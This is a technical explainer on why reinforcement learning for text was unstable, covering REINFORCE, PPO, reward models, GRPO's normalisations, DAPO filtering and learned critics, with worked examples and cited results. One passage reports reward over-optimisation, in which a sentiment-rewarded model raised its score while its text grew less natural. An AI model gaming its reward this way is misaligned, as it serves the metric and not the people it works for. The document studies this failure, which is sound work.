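# Why reinforcement learning on text was unstable, and what made it work

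## Language generation as a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number (the reward), and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. A language model is a neural network that takes in some text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). From 2015 on, researchers combined the two by having a model write a whole translation, caption or summary, scoring the result, and using the score to adjust the model. The approach is now central to training chat assistants, but for years it had a poor reputation. As late as 2022, *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues) named training instability as a main obstacle and suggested that the large number of possible tokens might be a cause.

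### States, actions and rewards

The usual formal description of text generation is a Markov decision process, as in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026). The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The policy, which assigns probabilities to actions, is the language model itself. Each action adds its token to the end of the text, and the longer text is the new state. The environment adds no randomness, so all the chance comes from sampling tokens. An episode runs from the prompt to a special end token or a maximum length. Every step earns a reward of zero except the last, which earns the score of the finished text.

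Many reinforcement learning problems also have a discount, a factor that makes distant rewards count for less. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that almost everyone working on text sets it to 1, meaning no discount, because the score belongs to the whole text and there is no principled reason to give the opening words less credit than the closing ones.

Since only the whole text earns a score, we can also treat the entire text as one action, chosen once in response to the prompt, instead of treating each token as a separate decision. This is called a contextual bandit, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, where each pull gives one payout. *CPGD* (2025) defines both versions, as token-level and response-level processes. They have the same objective, because the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, and the token rewards are all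 zero except the last, so they add up to the final score. The two views lead to different training methods, however. The token view makes it natural to estimate how promising a half-finished text is, using a value function, while the bandit view does without such estimates.

Some researchers think that treating each token as a separate action is mostly unnecessary. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argued that there is no need to model partial texts when only complete ones earn a reward, and its whole-text method beat the standard token-level one on every pairing of dataset and model tested. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) went further. It showed that GRPO, a popular method that samples several answers to one prompt and compares their scores, reduces to something close to supervised learning on the model's own filtered answers. The derivation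 drops some terms of the method and assumes that every token in an answer gets an equal share of the credit. The supervised version must also lower the probability of failed answers, which ordinary supervised fine-tuning never does. The result describes GRPO well, but it doesn't cover methods that give different tokens different credit. It also doesn't settle much about models that call tools or browse the web partway through an answer, because the environment then responds between actions.

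In practice, people mix the views freely. For example, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls its setup a bandit environment but applies a penalty at each token.

### What imitation leaves out

Before any reinforcement learning, a text generator learns by imitation. Given a human-written text w₁, …, w_T, training minimizes the cross-entropy loss:

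L = − Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

At each position, training shows the model the true preceding words and raises the probability it assigns to the true next one. The standard measure of performance is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. It is roughly the number of words the model is choosing among. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) put perplexity at about 50 for a good model on one of their datasets and near 10,000, the size of the vocabulary, for an untrained one.

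Ranzato and colleagues saw two problems with stopping there. They named one of them exposure bias. During training, the model only continues text written by people, but in use it continues its own. One odd word produces a context unlike anything in the training data, which makes another odd word more likely, so errors accumulate.

An earlier remedy was to replace some of the words in the training input with the model's own, while keeping the human text as the target. This can teach the model to make mistakes. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the target for the next word is still "walk", so the model learns to write it twice. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it scores the text the model wrote instead of setting a fixed target at each position.

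Researchers disagree about how much exposure bias matters. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, gave a model opening passages of 20 to 60 words, either human-written or its own, and compared the continuations. If errors compound, human openings should help, and longer ones should help more. They barely helped, and the ratio of quality scores stayed between 0.998 and 1.003. Even after shuffled openings, the model returned to fairly good text. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion using a bound from the theory of imitation learning. If a model makes an average error of ε per token on human contexts, its total error over T tokens of its own text lies between Tε (errors don't compound) and T²ε (the worst case). They had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, complete passages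 of up to 512 tokens, and the error grew almost quadratically. It exceeded the level expected without compounding by 39% with ordinary sampling and by 61% when the program always took the most likely token. Perplexity doesn't capture this growth because it is measured on human contexts.

Length probably explains part of the disagreement, because drift that can't be seen after 60 words may be obvious after 500. Arora and colleagues had to use a second, fine-tuned GPT-2 as a stand-in for correct text, so their percentages depend on that choice. But the effect persists in newer models. In *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026), a small model trained to imitate much larger ones accumulated errors quickly when continuing its own text. The larger models' predictions also drifted when they continued the small model's text, so having a teacher model correct a student's text does not fully solve the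 problem.

The other complaint, which is less contested, is that cross-entropy isn't the measure anyone wants to optimize. Researchers judged translations by BLEU, which combines the shares of a text's one- to four-word sequences that also occur in a human reference and penalizes texts that are too short. For summaries they used ROUGE, which makes the reverse comparison; ROUGE-2 is the share of the reference's two-word sequences that appear in the output. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Keneshloo, Shi and colleagues, 2018) lists such mismatches between training loss and test measure as one of the field's two basic problems, along with exposure bias. A tiny change in the model's parameters either swaps a word in the output or leaves the text, and therefore its score, unchanged. These scores therefore have no useful derivative, and neither do human readers' judgments,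 so ordinary gradient training can't optimize either.

The choice of which measure to train on matters a good deal. When Ranzato and colleagues trained a summarizer on ROUGE, it scored 5.80 on BLEU, lower than the plain imitation model's 8.16. Training on BLEU instead gave a BLEU score of 9.32.

### The REINFORCE gradient

The way around the missing derivative is a short piece of algebra behind REINFORCE, a method that Ronald Williams published in 1992. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model answers prompt x with text y, and R(x, y) for the reward. The goal is to maximize the expected reward:

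J = Σ_y π(y | x) R(x, y)

The model's parameters appear only in π, so R never needs differentiating:

∇J = Σ_y R(x, y) ∇π(y | x)

This sum runs over every possible text, which is hopeless to compute. But the chain rule gives ∇ log π = ∇π / π, so ∇π can be replaced by π ∇ log π, and the sum turns back into an average over texts the model itself would write:

∇J = E[ R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ] = E[ R(x, y) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

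Here aₜ is the token at step t and sₜ is the text before it. Because an average can be estimated by sampling, we can have the model write something, score it, and raise the log-probability of each of its tokens in proportion to the score. This is the cross-entropy update, except that the model writes the target text and the reward multiplies the step. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the update is the same as training the model to imitate its own correct answers.

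The formula multiplies every token's term by the same number, R, whether the token was a good or bad choice. The estimate is also very noisy with few samples, so in practice nearly everyone subtracts a baseline from R to reduce the noise.

### The PPO objective

REINFORCE in its pure form uses each batch of text for one update and then throws it away. That is wasteful, since writing the text is slow. Taking many steps on the same batch, however, often leads to "destructively large policy updates", in the words of Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Their method, PPO, maximizes

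E[ min( ρₜ Aₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ ) ],  where ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

The ratio ρ is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older policy that generated the batch. It starts at 1 and corrects for the data being slightly out of date. The advantage A is how much better the token did than expected, usually computed with a learned value function. Clipping keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, with ε typically 0.2. The objective then uses the smaller of two products, ρ times A and the clipped ratio times A.

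Suppose a token had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage. Updates raise its probability, but once it passes 0.12 the objective is flat, so the token stops contributing to the gradient. If updates meant for other tokens instead lower its probability to 0.07, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the gradient still pushes the probability back up at full strength. The reverse holds for a token with a negative advantage, where the downward push ends at 0.08. Clipping removes the incentive for a large change but does not prevent one.

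### Reward models and the three-stage recipe

BLEU and ROUGE are cheap but crude, while human judgment is good but far too slow to score every sample in a training run. The compromise is a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. Ouyang and colleagues, working at OpenAI, showed labelers between four and nine answers to the same prompt and had them rank the lot. For each pair, with y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the other, training minimized

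− log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where r is the reward model's score and σ the logistic function. The difference between two scores is thus the log-odds of a preference: a gap of 1 means a predicted 73% chance that the labeler picks the higher-scoring answer. The resulting models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training group about 70% of the time. That sounds poor until one learns that the labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

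The full recipe has three stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning. People write example answers and the model learns to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Reward modelling. People rank the model's outputs, here for 33,000 prompts, and a second network learns to predict the rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model answers new prompts (31,000, with no human labels), the reward model scores the answers, and PPO updates the policy. A KL penalty discourages it from moving far from where it began.

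For mathematics and code, much recent work replaces the reward model with a program that tests whether the answer is right and returns 1 or 0. The reinforcement learning stage is otherwise much the same.

### Four failures with one name

Researchers have used "instability" for at least four different things, and a cure for one can be useless against another.

Sometimes the model learns nothing and its reward stays flat. Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time on any of their three tasks, because a model that starts by writing random words almost never writes anything worth rewarding.

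Collapse is a different failure, in which the model loses reward, variety or coherence it previously had. The clearest early numbers come from simulated robots rather than text. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, Schulman and colleagues got 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. The negative score came from one task where training left the robot worse off than random movement. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) describes the same kind of failure in models that write long chains of reasoning and attributes it to the value function.

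In other runs, the reward rises while the text gets worse. Ramamurthy and colleagues trained a model to continue film reviews, using a program that detects positive sentiment as the reward. Without a KL penalty, the model easily reached high reward, but the perplexity of its text, as measured by another language model, rose, a sign that the text was less natural. The optimizer is not at fault here, because it increased the reward it was given. This failure is the hardest to notice because the reward curve, which people monitor during training, keeps rising.

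Finally, two runs that differ only in the random seed, the number that determines sampling and other chance elements of training, can reach very different results. This variation is often lost in published results because scores are averaged across runs. Schulman and colleagues averaged 21 runs into one score per setting, and Ramamurthy and colleagues also reported averages over several seeds. A mean of 0.5 could come from consistently mediocre runs or from a mix of very good runs and failures, a difference that matters to anyone planning to pay for a single large run.

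### From captions to instructions, 2015–2022

In 2015 Ranzato and colleagues at Facebook got reinforcement learning to work on headline writing, translation and image captioning by starting from a model trained by imitation. They gained one to three points over imitation alone. Bahdanau and colleagues added a learned critic in 2016. In 2017 Rennie and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to captioning, and Paulus and colleagues applied it to summarization. PPO was published the same year, and Christiano and colleagues used human preferences to train simulated robots and Atari players. Ziegler and colleagues trained language models on human preferences in 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues did so for summarization in 2020.

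Ouyang and colleagues then applied the recipe to following general instructions in 2022. Their labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But in the same year, Ramamurthy and colleagues reported that there was still little consensus on whether reinforcement learning was worth the trouble compared with collecting more examples to imitate.

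## One score for a whole text: noisy gradients and baselines

Much of the early trouble came from giving a whole text a single score, which doesn't show which words helped or hurt. Suppose a captioning model writes "a man riding a red horse on a beach" for a photo of a brown horse and gets a middling score. REINFORCE gives "red" exactly as much credit as "horse". This is correct on average, since over thousands of captions "red" will turn up in the worse-scoring ones and lose probability to "brown". But a single caption is poor evidence about any of its words, because the score also depends on all the others.

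The noise in a text's gradient grows with the text's length, because the gradient is a sum with one term per token. If each term has variance V and the terms are roughly uncorrelated, the sum over L tokens has variance VL. He, Luo and colleagues tested this in *VL Norm* (2025) by having a 7-billion-parameter model write 128 answers to one mathematics question. They measured how far each answer's gradient lay from the average gradient, and the squared distance rose in proportion to the answer's length. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) reached a compatible theoretical result, that the safe step size for training depends directly on response length.

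### Two small examples

Suppose a model can write only two texts, A with a reward of 0.8 and B with a reward of 0.9, and writes each half the time. Its single parameter is the log-odds of B. Raising it by a small amount raises B's log-probability by half that amount and lowers A's by the same.

If the model samples B, REINFORCE estimates the gradient as 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and B becomes more likely. If it samples A, the estimate is 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.40, and A becomes more likely, although A is the worse text. Both rewards are positive, so each update makes the sampled text more likely. The average of the two estimates is 0.025, which favors B, but each estimate is off by 0.425, which is 17 times the average itself. Averaging about 290 samples (17²) reduces the typical error to 0.025, the same size as the average.

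If we subtract 0.85 from both rewards, either sample gives the exact gradient. Sampling B gives 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, and sampling A gives −0.05 × (−0.5) = 0.025.

Subtracting a baseline doesn't help in the other example, where a program checks the model's answers and returns 1 or 0, and the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. The chance that 64 samples contain no success is 0.999⁶⁴, or about 94%. In those batches every reward is 0, so the gradient is 0 and the model learns nothing. In the other 6%, a single success puts the estimated success rate at 1 in 64, about 16 times its true value. The estimate is still right on average, but most batches produce no update and a few produce one that is much too large. A batch would need 693 samples to have an even chance of containing a success.

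### Why a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged

The number 0.85 was a baseline. To see why subtracting it is legitimate, take any number b that doesn't depend on the sampled text y, and compute what it contributes to the expected gradient:

E[ b ∇ log π(y | x) ] = b Σ_y π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = b Σ_y ∇π(y | x) = b ∇ Σ_y π(y | x) = b ∇1 = 0

The second step uses the identity behind REINFORCE, π ∇ log π = ∇π. The last step holds because probabilities sum to 1 for any parameters, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The same argument works one token at a time. In that case b may also depend on the text written so far, so it can be a learned value function.

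The proof holds for bad baselines too. Subtracting 5 in the first example would give estimates of −2.05 and 2.10, which still average 0.025 but are far noisier than before. A good baseline is close to the expected reward for the particular prompt, and the methods below estimate that reward in different ways without training a second network.

### Running averages and the greedy output

The simplest baseline is an average of recent rewards, for example b ← 0.99 b + 0.01 R̄, where R̄ is the mean reward of the latest batch. It takes almost no computation, but it is the same for every prompt. If captions of cats usually score 1.2 and captions of street scenes 0.6, training with a baseline of 0.9 raises the probability of nearly every cat caption, good or bad.

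Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, used the model's own greedy output instead, meaning the caption ŷ it produces by always taking the most likely word. The gradient estimate becomes

( R(y) − R(ŷ) ) ∇ log π(y | x)

Training makes a sampled caption more probable only if it scores higher than the caption the model would currently produce in use. This requires generating one extra caption per image.

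They tested this on about 113,000 training images, with CIDEr as the reward. CIDEr measures how many word sequences a caption shares with human captions of the same image, giving rare sequences more weight. The imitation-trained model they started from, whose training they had deliberately cut short, scored about 98. Averaged over four seeds, REINFORCE scored 110.4 without a baseline, 113.2 with a learned baseline and 113.8 with the greedy baseline. So plain REINFORCE added about 12 points, and using a baseline added about three more. With a trained starting model and a reward that is rarely zero, captioning worked even without a baseline.

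Over most of training, the greedy baseline gave lower gradient variance than the learned one, but in the first epoch it gave much higher variance. Most sampled captions then scored well below the greedy caption, so the baseline was too high. The greedy baseline estimates the score of the model's best guess, whereas the ideal baseline is the score of an average sample.

### The other samples as the baseline

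A more direct estimate of an average sample is the average of some samples. If the model writes K texts for the same prompt, the leave-one-out baseline for text k is the mean reward of the rest:

b_k = (1 / (K − 1)) Σ_{j ≠ k} R(y_j)

Leaving out text k matters for the proof because b_k then doesn't depend on y_k. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, compared this baseline with the greedy one, using five sampled captions per image for both. Switching from the greedy baseline to this one raised CIDEr on all four architectures, from 126.6 to 129.6 on the strongest and by 0.8 on the weakest. With longer training and larger batches, the average gain on one architecture shrank to 0.6 points, but it appeared in all five seeds. Gradient variance was also lower throughout. A single sampled caption was a slightly worse baseline than the greedy caption, scoring 122.1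 against 122.7, because one random caption's score is a very noisy estimate of the average.

GRPO subtracts the mean μ of the whole group of G answers and then divides by the group's standard deviation σ:

A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ

Since μ includes R_i, it seems to break the condition of the proof. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the short argument for why this is harmless:

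R_i − μ = ((G − 1) / G) (R_i − b_i)

where b_i is the leave-one-out baseline. If one answer in four is right, leave-one-out gives it an advantage of 1 and each of the others −1/3, while subtracting the mean gives 3/4 and −1/4. Everything shrinks by the same factor, and a slightly higher learning rate undoes it.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

The division by σ is more contentious. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, called it a difficulty bias because σ is small for questions the model almost always or almost never gets right, so dividing by it gives those questions more weight. *What Broke & Why* (2026) goes further and says that nearly unanimous groups count most.

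That is true of single answers but not of whole groups. In a group of eight with one right answer, σ is 0.33 and the right answer gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 in a group split evenly. The seven wrong answers, however, get only −0.38 each. Bay and Yearick proved that with rewards of 0 and 1 the group's total update is exactly

σ × (average gradient of log π over right answers − the same average over wrong answers)

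and that without the division the factor is σ². For a given difference between right and wrong answers, an evenly split group therefore carries the most weight either way. Its lead over the one-in-eight group is 1.5 to 1 with the division and 2.3 to 1 without.

*SocialRL* (2026) proves that as the group size G grows, GRPO's gradient for a single prompt approaches the direction of the true policy gradient, with an error that shrinks as 1/G. This is consistent with the charge of bias, because the theorem leaves a scale factor of 1/σ. For one prompt, this factor changes only the step size, but σ differs between prompts, so it changes the direction of the gradient summed over many prompts.

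With large groups, the division changes what training maximizes from the success rate p to 2 arcsin √p. This function is steepest near 0 and 1, so going from 1% to 2% success counts about four times as much as going from 50% to 51%. Whether that is a flaw depends on the goal. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with 6,000 one-parameter "prompts" and no language model, GRPO made progress on the hardest prompts, while the version without the division stalled on them.

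### Dividing by length

GRPO also averages the loss over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers, which divides each answer's gradient by its length. If two answers are equally wrong but one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, the longer one gets a tenth as much penalty per token, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. It also reinforces short right answers more than long ones. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although the PPO formula doesn't contain it.

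Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, drops both divisions and uses a constant in place of the length. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, answers under GRPO kept getting longer even as the reward leveled off. Dr. GRPO stopped this growth and shortened the wrong answers while maintaining accuracy. Part of the growth in length, which people had often read as a sign of emerging reasoning ability, was apparently an artifact of the loss. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also found that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones in a small model trained with GRPO's averaging.

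Dividing by length is meant to steady training by giving less weight to long answers, which have noisier gradients. He et al. compared four rules, keeping the rest of the method fixed. In the table, L_i is the length of answer i and M is a constant. The scores are average accuracies for models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on CountDown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, and on a set of mathematics tests.

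| Rule | Weight on answer i | CountDown 3B | CountDown 7B | Math 3B | Math 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 / (G L_i) | 0.811 | 0.827 | 0.509 | 0.573 |
| DAPO | 1 / Σ_j L_j | 0.800 | 0.804 | 0.505 | 0.578 |
| Dr. GRPO | 1 / (G M) | 0.781 | 0.790 | 0.502 | 0.576 |
| VL Norm | (1/M) × (1/L_i) / Σ_j (1/L_j) | 0.847 | 0.821 | 0.506 | 0.590 |

On CountDown, dividing by length worked better than dividing by the constant. On mathematics, the first three rules performed too similarly to rank. He and colleagues describe their own rule, VL Norm, as unbiased, but this assumes that short and long answers have the same expected gradient, which is false if wrong answers tend to be longer. Within a group, VL Norm weights answers in the same proportions as GRPO does, so it keeps the preference that Liu and colleagues objected to. It does stop the whole update from shrinking as answers get longer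 during training.

### Groups whose answers all score the same

If every answer in a group is right, or every answer is wrong, all the advantages are 0. *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) gives the probability of this for a success rate p:

p^G + (1 − p)^G

For the model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, 99.2% of groups of eight are uninformative. Such groups are also common on ordinary training data. Bay and Yearick put the share at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of about 216,000 problems with measured success rates. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a share of 85% at the worst point of training.

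*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards these groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. This was the last in a series of changes that raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 30 to 50, and it produced the largest single gain, from 42 to 50. The effect was similar on CountDown, where He and colleagues added DAPO's sampling to VL Norm and the 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.847 to 0.913. The filter becomes more useful as training goes on, because the share of prompts the model always solves keeps rising.

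Filtering doesn't make hard prompts any cheaper, though. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, one useful group of eight still costs about 1,000 samples on average. Researchers have tried to spend those samples better:

- *Prompt replay* (2026) reuses prompts that recently gave mixed results. Accuracy rose faster at first, but ordinary training eventually caught up.
- *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) samples more randomly on prompts that have stopped giving a signal, in the hope of getting a different answer.
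- *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the group comparison with a fixed advantage of +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones.

The fixed advantage equals 2(R − ½), so using it amounts to REINFORCE with a constant baseline of one half. Even when every attempt in a group fails, the model still gets an update, which makes all of those attempts less likely. *Gradient Starvation* proves that the expected update from such groups raises the chance of at least one success in G attempts. But when the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, one half is far from the expected reward, so the gradient is much noisier than it would be with a baseline near the true success rate. Lowering the probability of 64 wrong answers also does little to direct the model toward a right one.

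### Crediting single tokens with rollouts

All these baselines give every token in a text the same advantage. To tell tokens apart, we can stop after a given word, let the model finish the text several times, and average the scores. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, did this for each word of a sampled caption. With K completions y⁽¹⁾, …, y⁽ᴷ⁾ that all begin with the text up to and including word aₜ, the estimated value of choosing aₜ is

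Q(sₜ, aₜ) ≈ (1 / K) Σ_k R(y⁽ᵏ⁾)

If completions of "a man riding a" score 0.9 on average and completions of "a man riding a red" score 0.6, the word "red" was a mistake, regardless of the rest of the original caption. These extra completions are called Monte Carlo rollouts. Liu and colleagues also subtracted a learned baseline from each estimate.

They compared the method with MIXER, Ranzato and colleagues' procedure, which trains the opening words of each text by imitation and the rest by REINFORCE, then gradually shrinks the imitated part. They found MIXER "very sensitive" to the schedule for shrinking it, the learning rate, and the scaling of the baseline's gradient. Their training plot compares the best of ten MIXER runs with a single run using rollouts, and repeated rollout runs gave similar results.

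Final scores were closer than that suggests. On the public captioning leaderboard, where CIDEr is on a scale 100 times smaller, imitation scored 0.947, MIXER 0.924 and rollouts 1.013. But MIXER reached 0.991 once Liu and colleagues replaced its original optimizer with Adam, a more adaptive one, and tuned it. The optimizer and its settings accounted for three quarters of the gap between MIXER and rollouts, so how reliably rollouts trained is stronger evidence for them than their final scores.

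Rennie and colleagues also tried giving each word its own baseline by completing the caption greedily from that word's position. They found no significant further gain over their original greedy baseline, which was the same for every word. Captions may be too short for separate baselines to matter much.

Long texts have more to gain from rollouts, but the rollouts take too much computation. Because captions are very short, rollouts only doubled the training time compared with imitation. An answer of 5,000 tokens with three completions per token would need 15,000 extra completions, many of them thousands of tokens long.

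## Learned value functions and how to attach them

A value function, or critic, is a network that replaces these rollouts with a prediction. It takes a partial text and estimates the average score the policy would get if it finished the text from there. To train it, we have the policy write complete texts and move the critic's output at every position toward the score the finished text received. One pass of the critic over a 5,000-token answer then gives an estimate at every token.

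### From one score to a signal for each token

Let V(sₜ) be the critic's estimate just before token t. The temporal-difference error (TD error) measures how much that token changed the expected score:

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is the final score at the last token and zero before it, and the value after the last token is zero.

Suppose a captioning model describes a photo of a brown horse with four tokens: "a", "red", "horse" and the end token. The caption scores 0.7. The critic's estimates are 0.8 before the first word, 0.8 after "a", 0.5 after "red" and 0.6 after "horse". The TD errors are 0, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. They add up to −0.1, which is the final score minus the initial estimate.

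Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2015, gives each token its own TD error plus a shrinking share of the later ones:

Aₜ = δₜ + λ δₜ₊₁ + λ² δₜ₊₂ + …

The number λ lies between 0 and 1. For the caption, the advantages are:

| λ | "a" | "red" | "horse" | end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | −0.300 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | −0.113 | −0.225 | 0.150 | 0.100 |
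| 0.95 | −0.109 | −0.115 | 0.195 | 0.100 |
| 1 | −0.100 | −0.100 | 0.200 | 0.100 |

A whole-text baseline of 0.8 would give all four tokens an advantage of −0.1. With the critic, "horse" gets a positive advantage at every λ because it partly made up for the caption's bad start.

When λ is 1, the TD errors telescope and Aₜ is R − V(sₜ). The critic is then only a baseline, so a bad one adds noise but no bias. When λ is lower, the critic's later estimates replace part of the real score. In the top row, "red" gets −0.3 only because the critic's estimate for captions beginning "a red" is 0.5. These estimates are less noisy than the real score, which depends on everything written afterwards, but if they are wrong, the gradient is biased.

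### A critic that receives the reference answer

Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, trained a critic for machine translation that estimated more than one number per position. For every word in the vocabulary, it predicted the score the translator would get by choosing that word next and then continuing as usual. Writing Q(sₜ, a) for this prediction, the gradient estimate is

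Σₜ Σₐ Q(sₜ, a) ∇π(a | sₜ)

The inner sum runs over all words, whereas REINFORCE uses only the word the translator sampled, so a single translation also adjusts the probabilities of the alternatives at each position. Relying on the critic's predictions introduces bias because they are imperfect.

Bahdanau and colleagues made those predictions easier by giving the critic, but not the translator, the reference translation as an input. This helps because the score is computed by comparing the translator's output with that reference, and it is legitimate because the critic is used only during training.

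A critic and a translator trained together from scratch can mislead each other. A translator that writes random words earns almost no reward, so the critic learns nothing from it, and an untrained critic gives the translator no useful feedback. The translator was therefore first trained by imitation, then frozen while the critic learned to score its output, and finally trained together with the critic.

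The critic learned partly from its own estimates. Its target for a word was the immediate reward plus the average of its values for the possible next words, weighted by the translator's probabilities. Learning from its own estimates can make a network diverge, so a second copy of the critic (a target network) computed the targets. At each step, this copy moved a small fraction of the way toward the critic being trained. Training still made progress with a fraction of 0.1 but failed completely with a fraction of 1, which removes the lag between the two.

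Rare words caused another problem. The critic got feedback only on words the translator sampled, so nothing constrained its estimates for the others, and some were far too high. Since the gradient sums over the whole vocabulary, these errors pushed the translator toward words it had good reason to avoid. Bahdanau and colleagues added a penalty on the variance of the critic's estimates:

Σₐ ( Q(sₜ, a) − Q̄(sₜ) )²

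where Q̄ is the average over the vocabulary. In their ablations this penalty was about as important as the target network. Two other measures brought only moderate gains: sampling translations from a slower copy of the translator, and spreading the reward over the text by paying out the change in score after each word.

They also tried using the same critic only as a baseline for REINFORCE. The table gives BLEU scores for translations produced by always choosing the most likely next word. The English–French runs included some of the imitation loss.

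| Data | Imitation | REINFORCE, critic as baseline | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English, 153,000 pairs, convolutional encoder | 19.33 | 22.24 | 21.66 |
| German–English, 153,000 pairs, recurrent encoder | 25.82 | 27.42 | 27.27 |
| English–French, 12 million pairs | 29.33 | 29.83 | 30.85 |

With the convolutional encoder, REINFORCE with a simple linear baseline scored 20.92, so the critic helped in either role. On the small dataset, the critic did slightly better as a baseline than in full actor-critic training. Bahdanau and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, because the full actor-critic method fit the training set better, while the noisier gradients of the baseline version acted as a kind of regularization. On the large dataset, where overfitting matters less, actor-critic training scored a full point higher.

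Much of the gain over imitation disappeared with beam search, which tracks several candidate translations and picks the most probable. The lead fell from 1.5 points to 0.4 on English–French, and from 1.5 to 0.2 on German–English with the recurrent encoder.

### One network or two

Later critics for language models usually output one number per position, V(sₜ), instead of one for each possible next word. The method that takes the least compute is to add a value head to the policy, a small layer that multiplies the model's internal state by a vector of weights. The policy already computes that state, so the estimate takes almost no extra compute. But gradients from the critic's errors then also change the weights that generate text.

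In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used one network for both the policy and the value function. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, compared that design with a completely separate critic, which reached clearly higher reward. They explained that value updates to a shared network can partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. A new value head's predictions start out badly wrong, so its early gradients are large.

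Using separate networks also allowed the critic to start as a copy of the reward model, which already scored summaries. If the separate critic in the comparison started this way, part of its advantage may have come from better initial estimates rather than from protecting the policy.

A critic separate from the policy takes more memory. Stiennon and colleagues made the policy, reward model and critic the same size, and the KL penalty also requires a frozen copy of the starting model. At 6.7 billion parameters each, the four models total about 27 billion parameters, compared with 20 billion when the policy and critic share a network.

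*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared five open-source PPO setups. Only two, including the paper's own, initialized the critic from the reward model. The other three started from an ordinary language model with a new value head. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* proposes training a value model directly, before reinforcement learning begins, because no new information about rewards arrives once people have finished comparing texts.

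A separate critic also has to keep pace with the policy. To save time, Ivison and colleagues generated answers to 512 prompts at once instead of 64 and computed all the values in advance. This severely destabilized training, and they found that the critic's loss wasn't falling fast enough for the advantages to be reliable. Recomputing the values before each small update solved the problem.

### Why critics fell out of use

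After 2024, many systems dropped the critic and instead compared several answers to the same prompt. One reason was that a critic as large as the policy needs memory, computation and its own engineering (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026, *Le Critique*). Another was that critics were often inaccurate. *VinePPO* (2024) found that PPO's value network was poor at identifying which steps of an answer had mattered. *SPPO* responded to the same problems by treating the whole answer as one action, but kept a value function so that it needed only one sample per prompt.

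Standard PPO failed on long reasoning because of two settings that users had carried over from other work, though the failure looked like strong evidence against critics. When *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* applied standard PPO to a 32-billion-parameter model solving competition mathematics, the answers became much shorter and accuracy on the AIME competition ended at 5.6%. GRPO, which has no critic, reached 35.8% under the same conditions.

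One problem was starting the critic from a reward model. A reward model learns to score only finished texts, so it tends to give unfinished ones low scores, and its estimates drift upward as a text gets longer. If this drift adds 0.01 per token, every TD error is 0.01 too high. With λ at 0.95, the advantage estimate for a token with a hundred others after it is then about 0.2 too high, while the estimate for one near the end is barely affected. This taught the policy to favor tokens that come early, and the long chains of reasoning disappeared.

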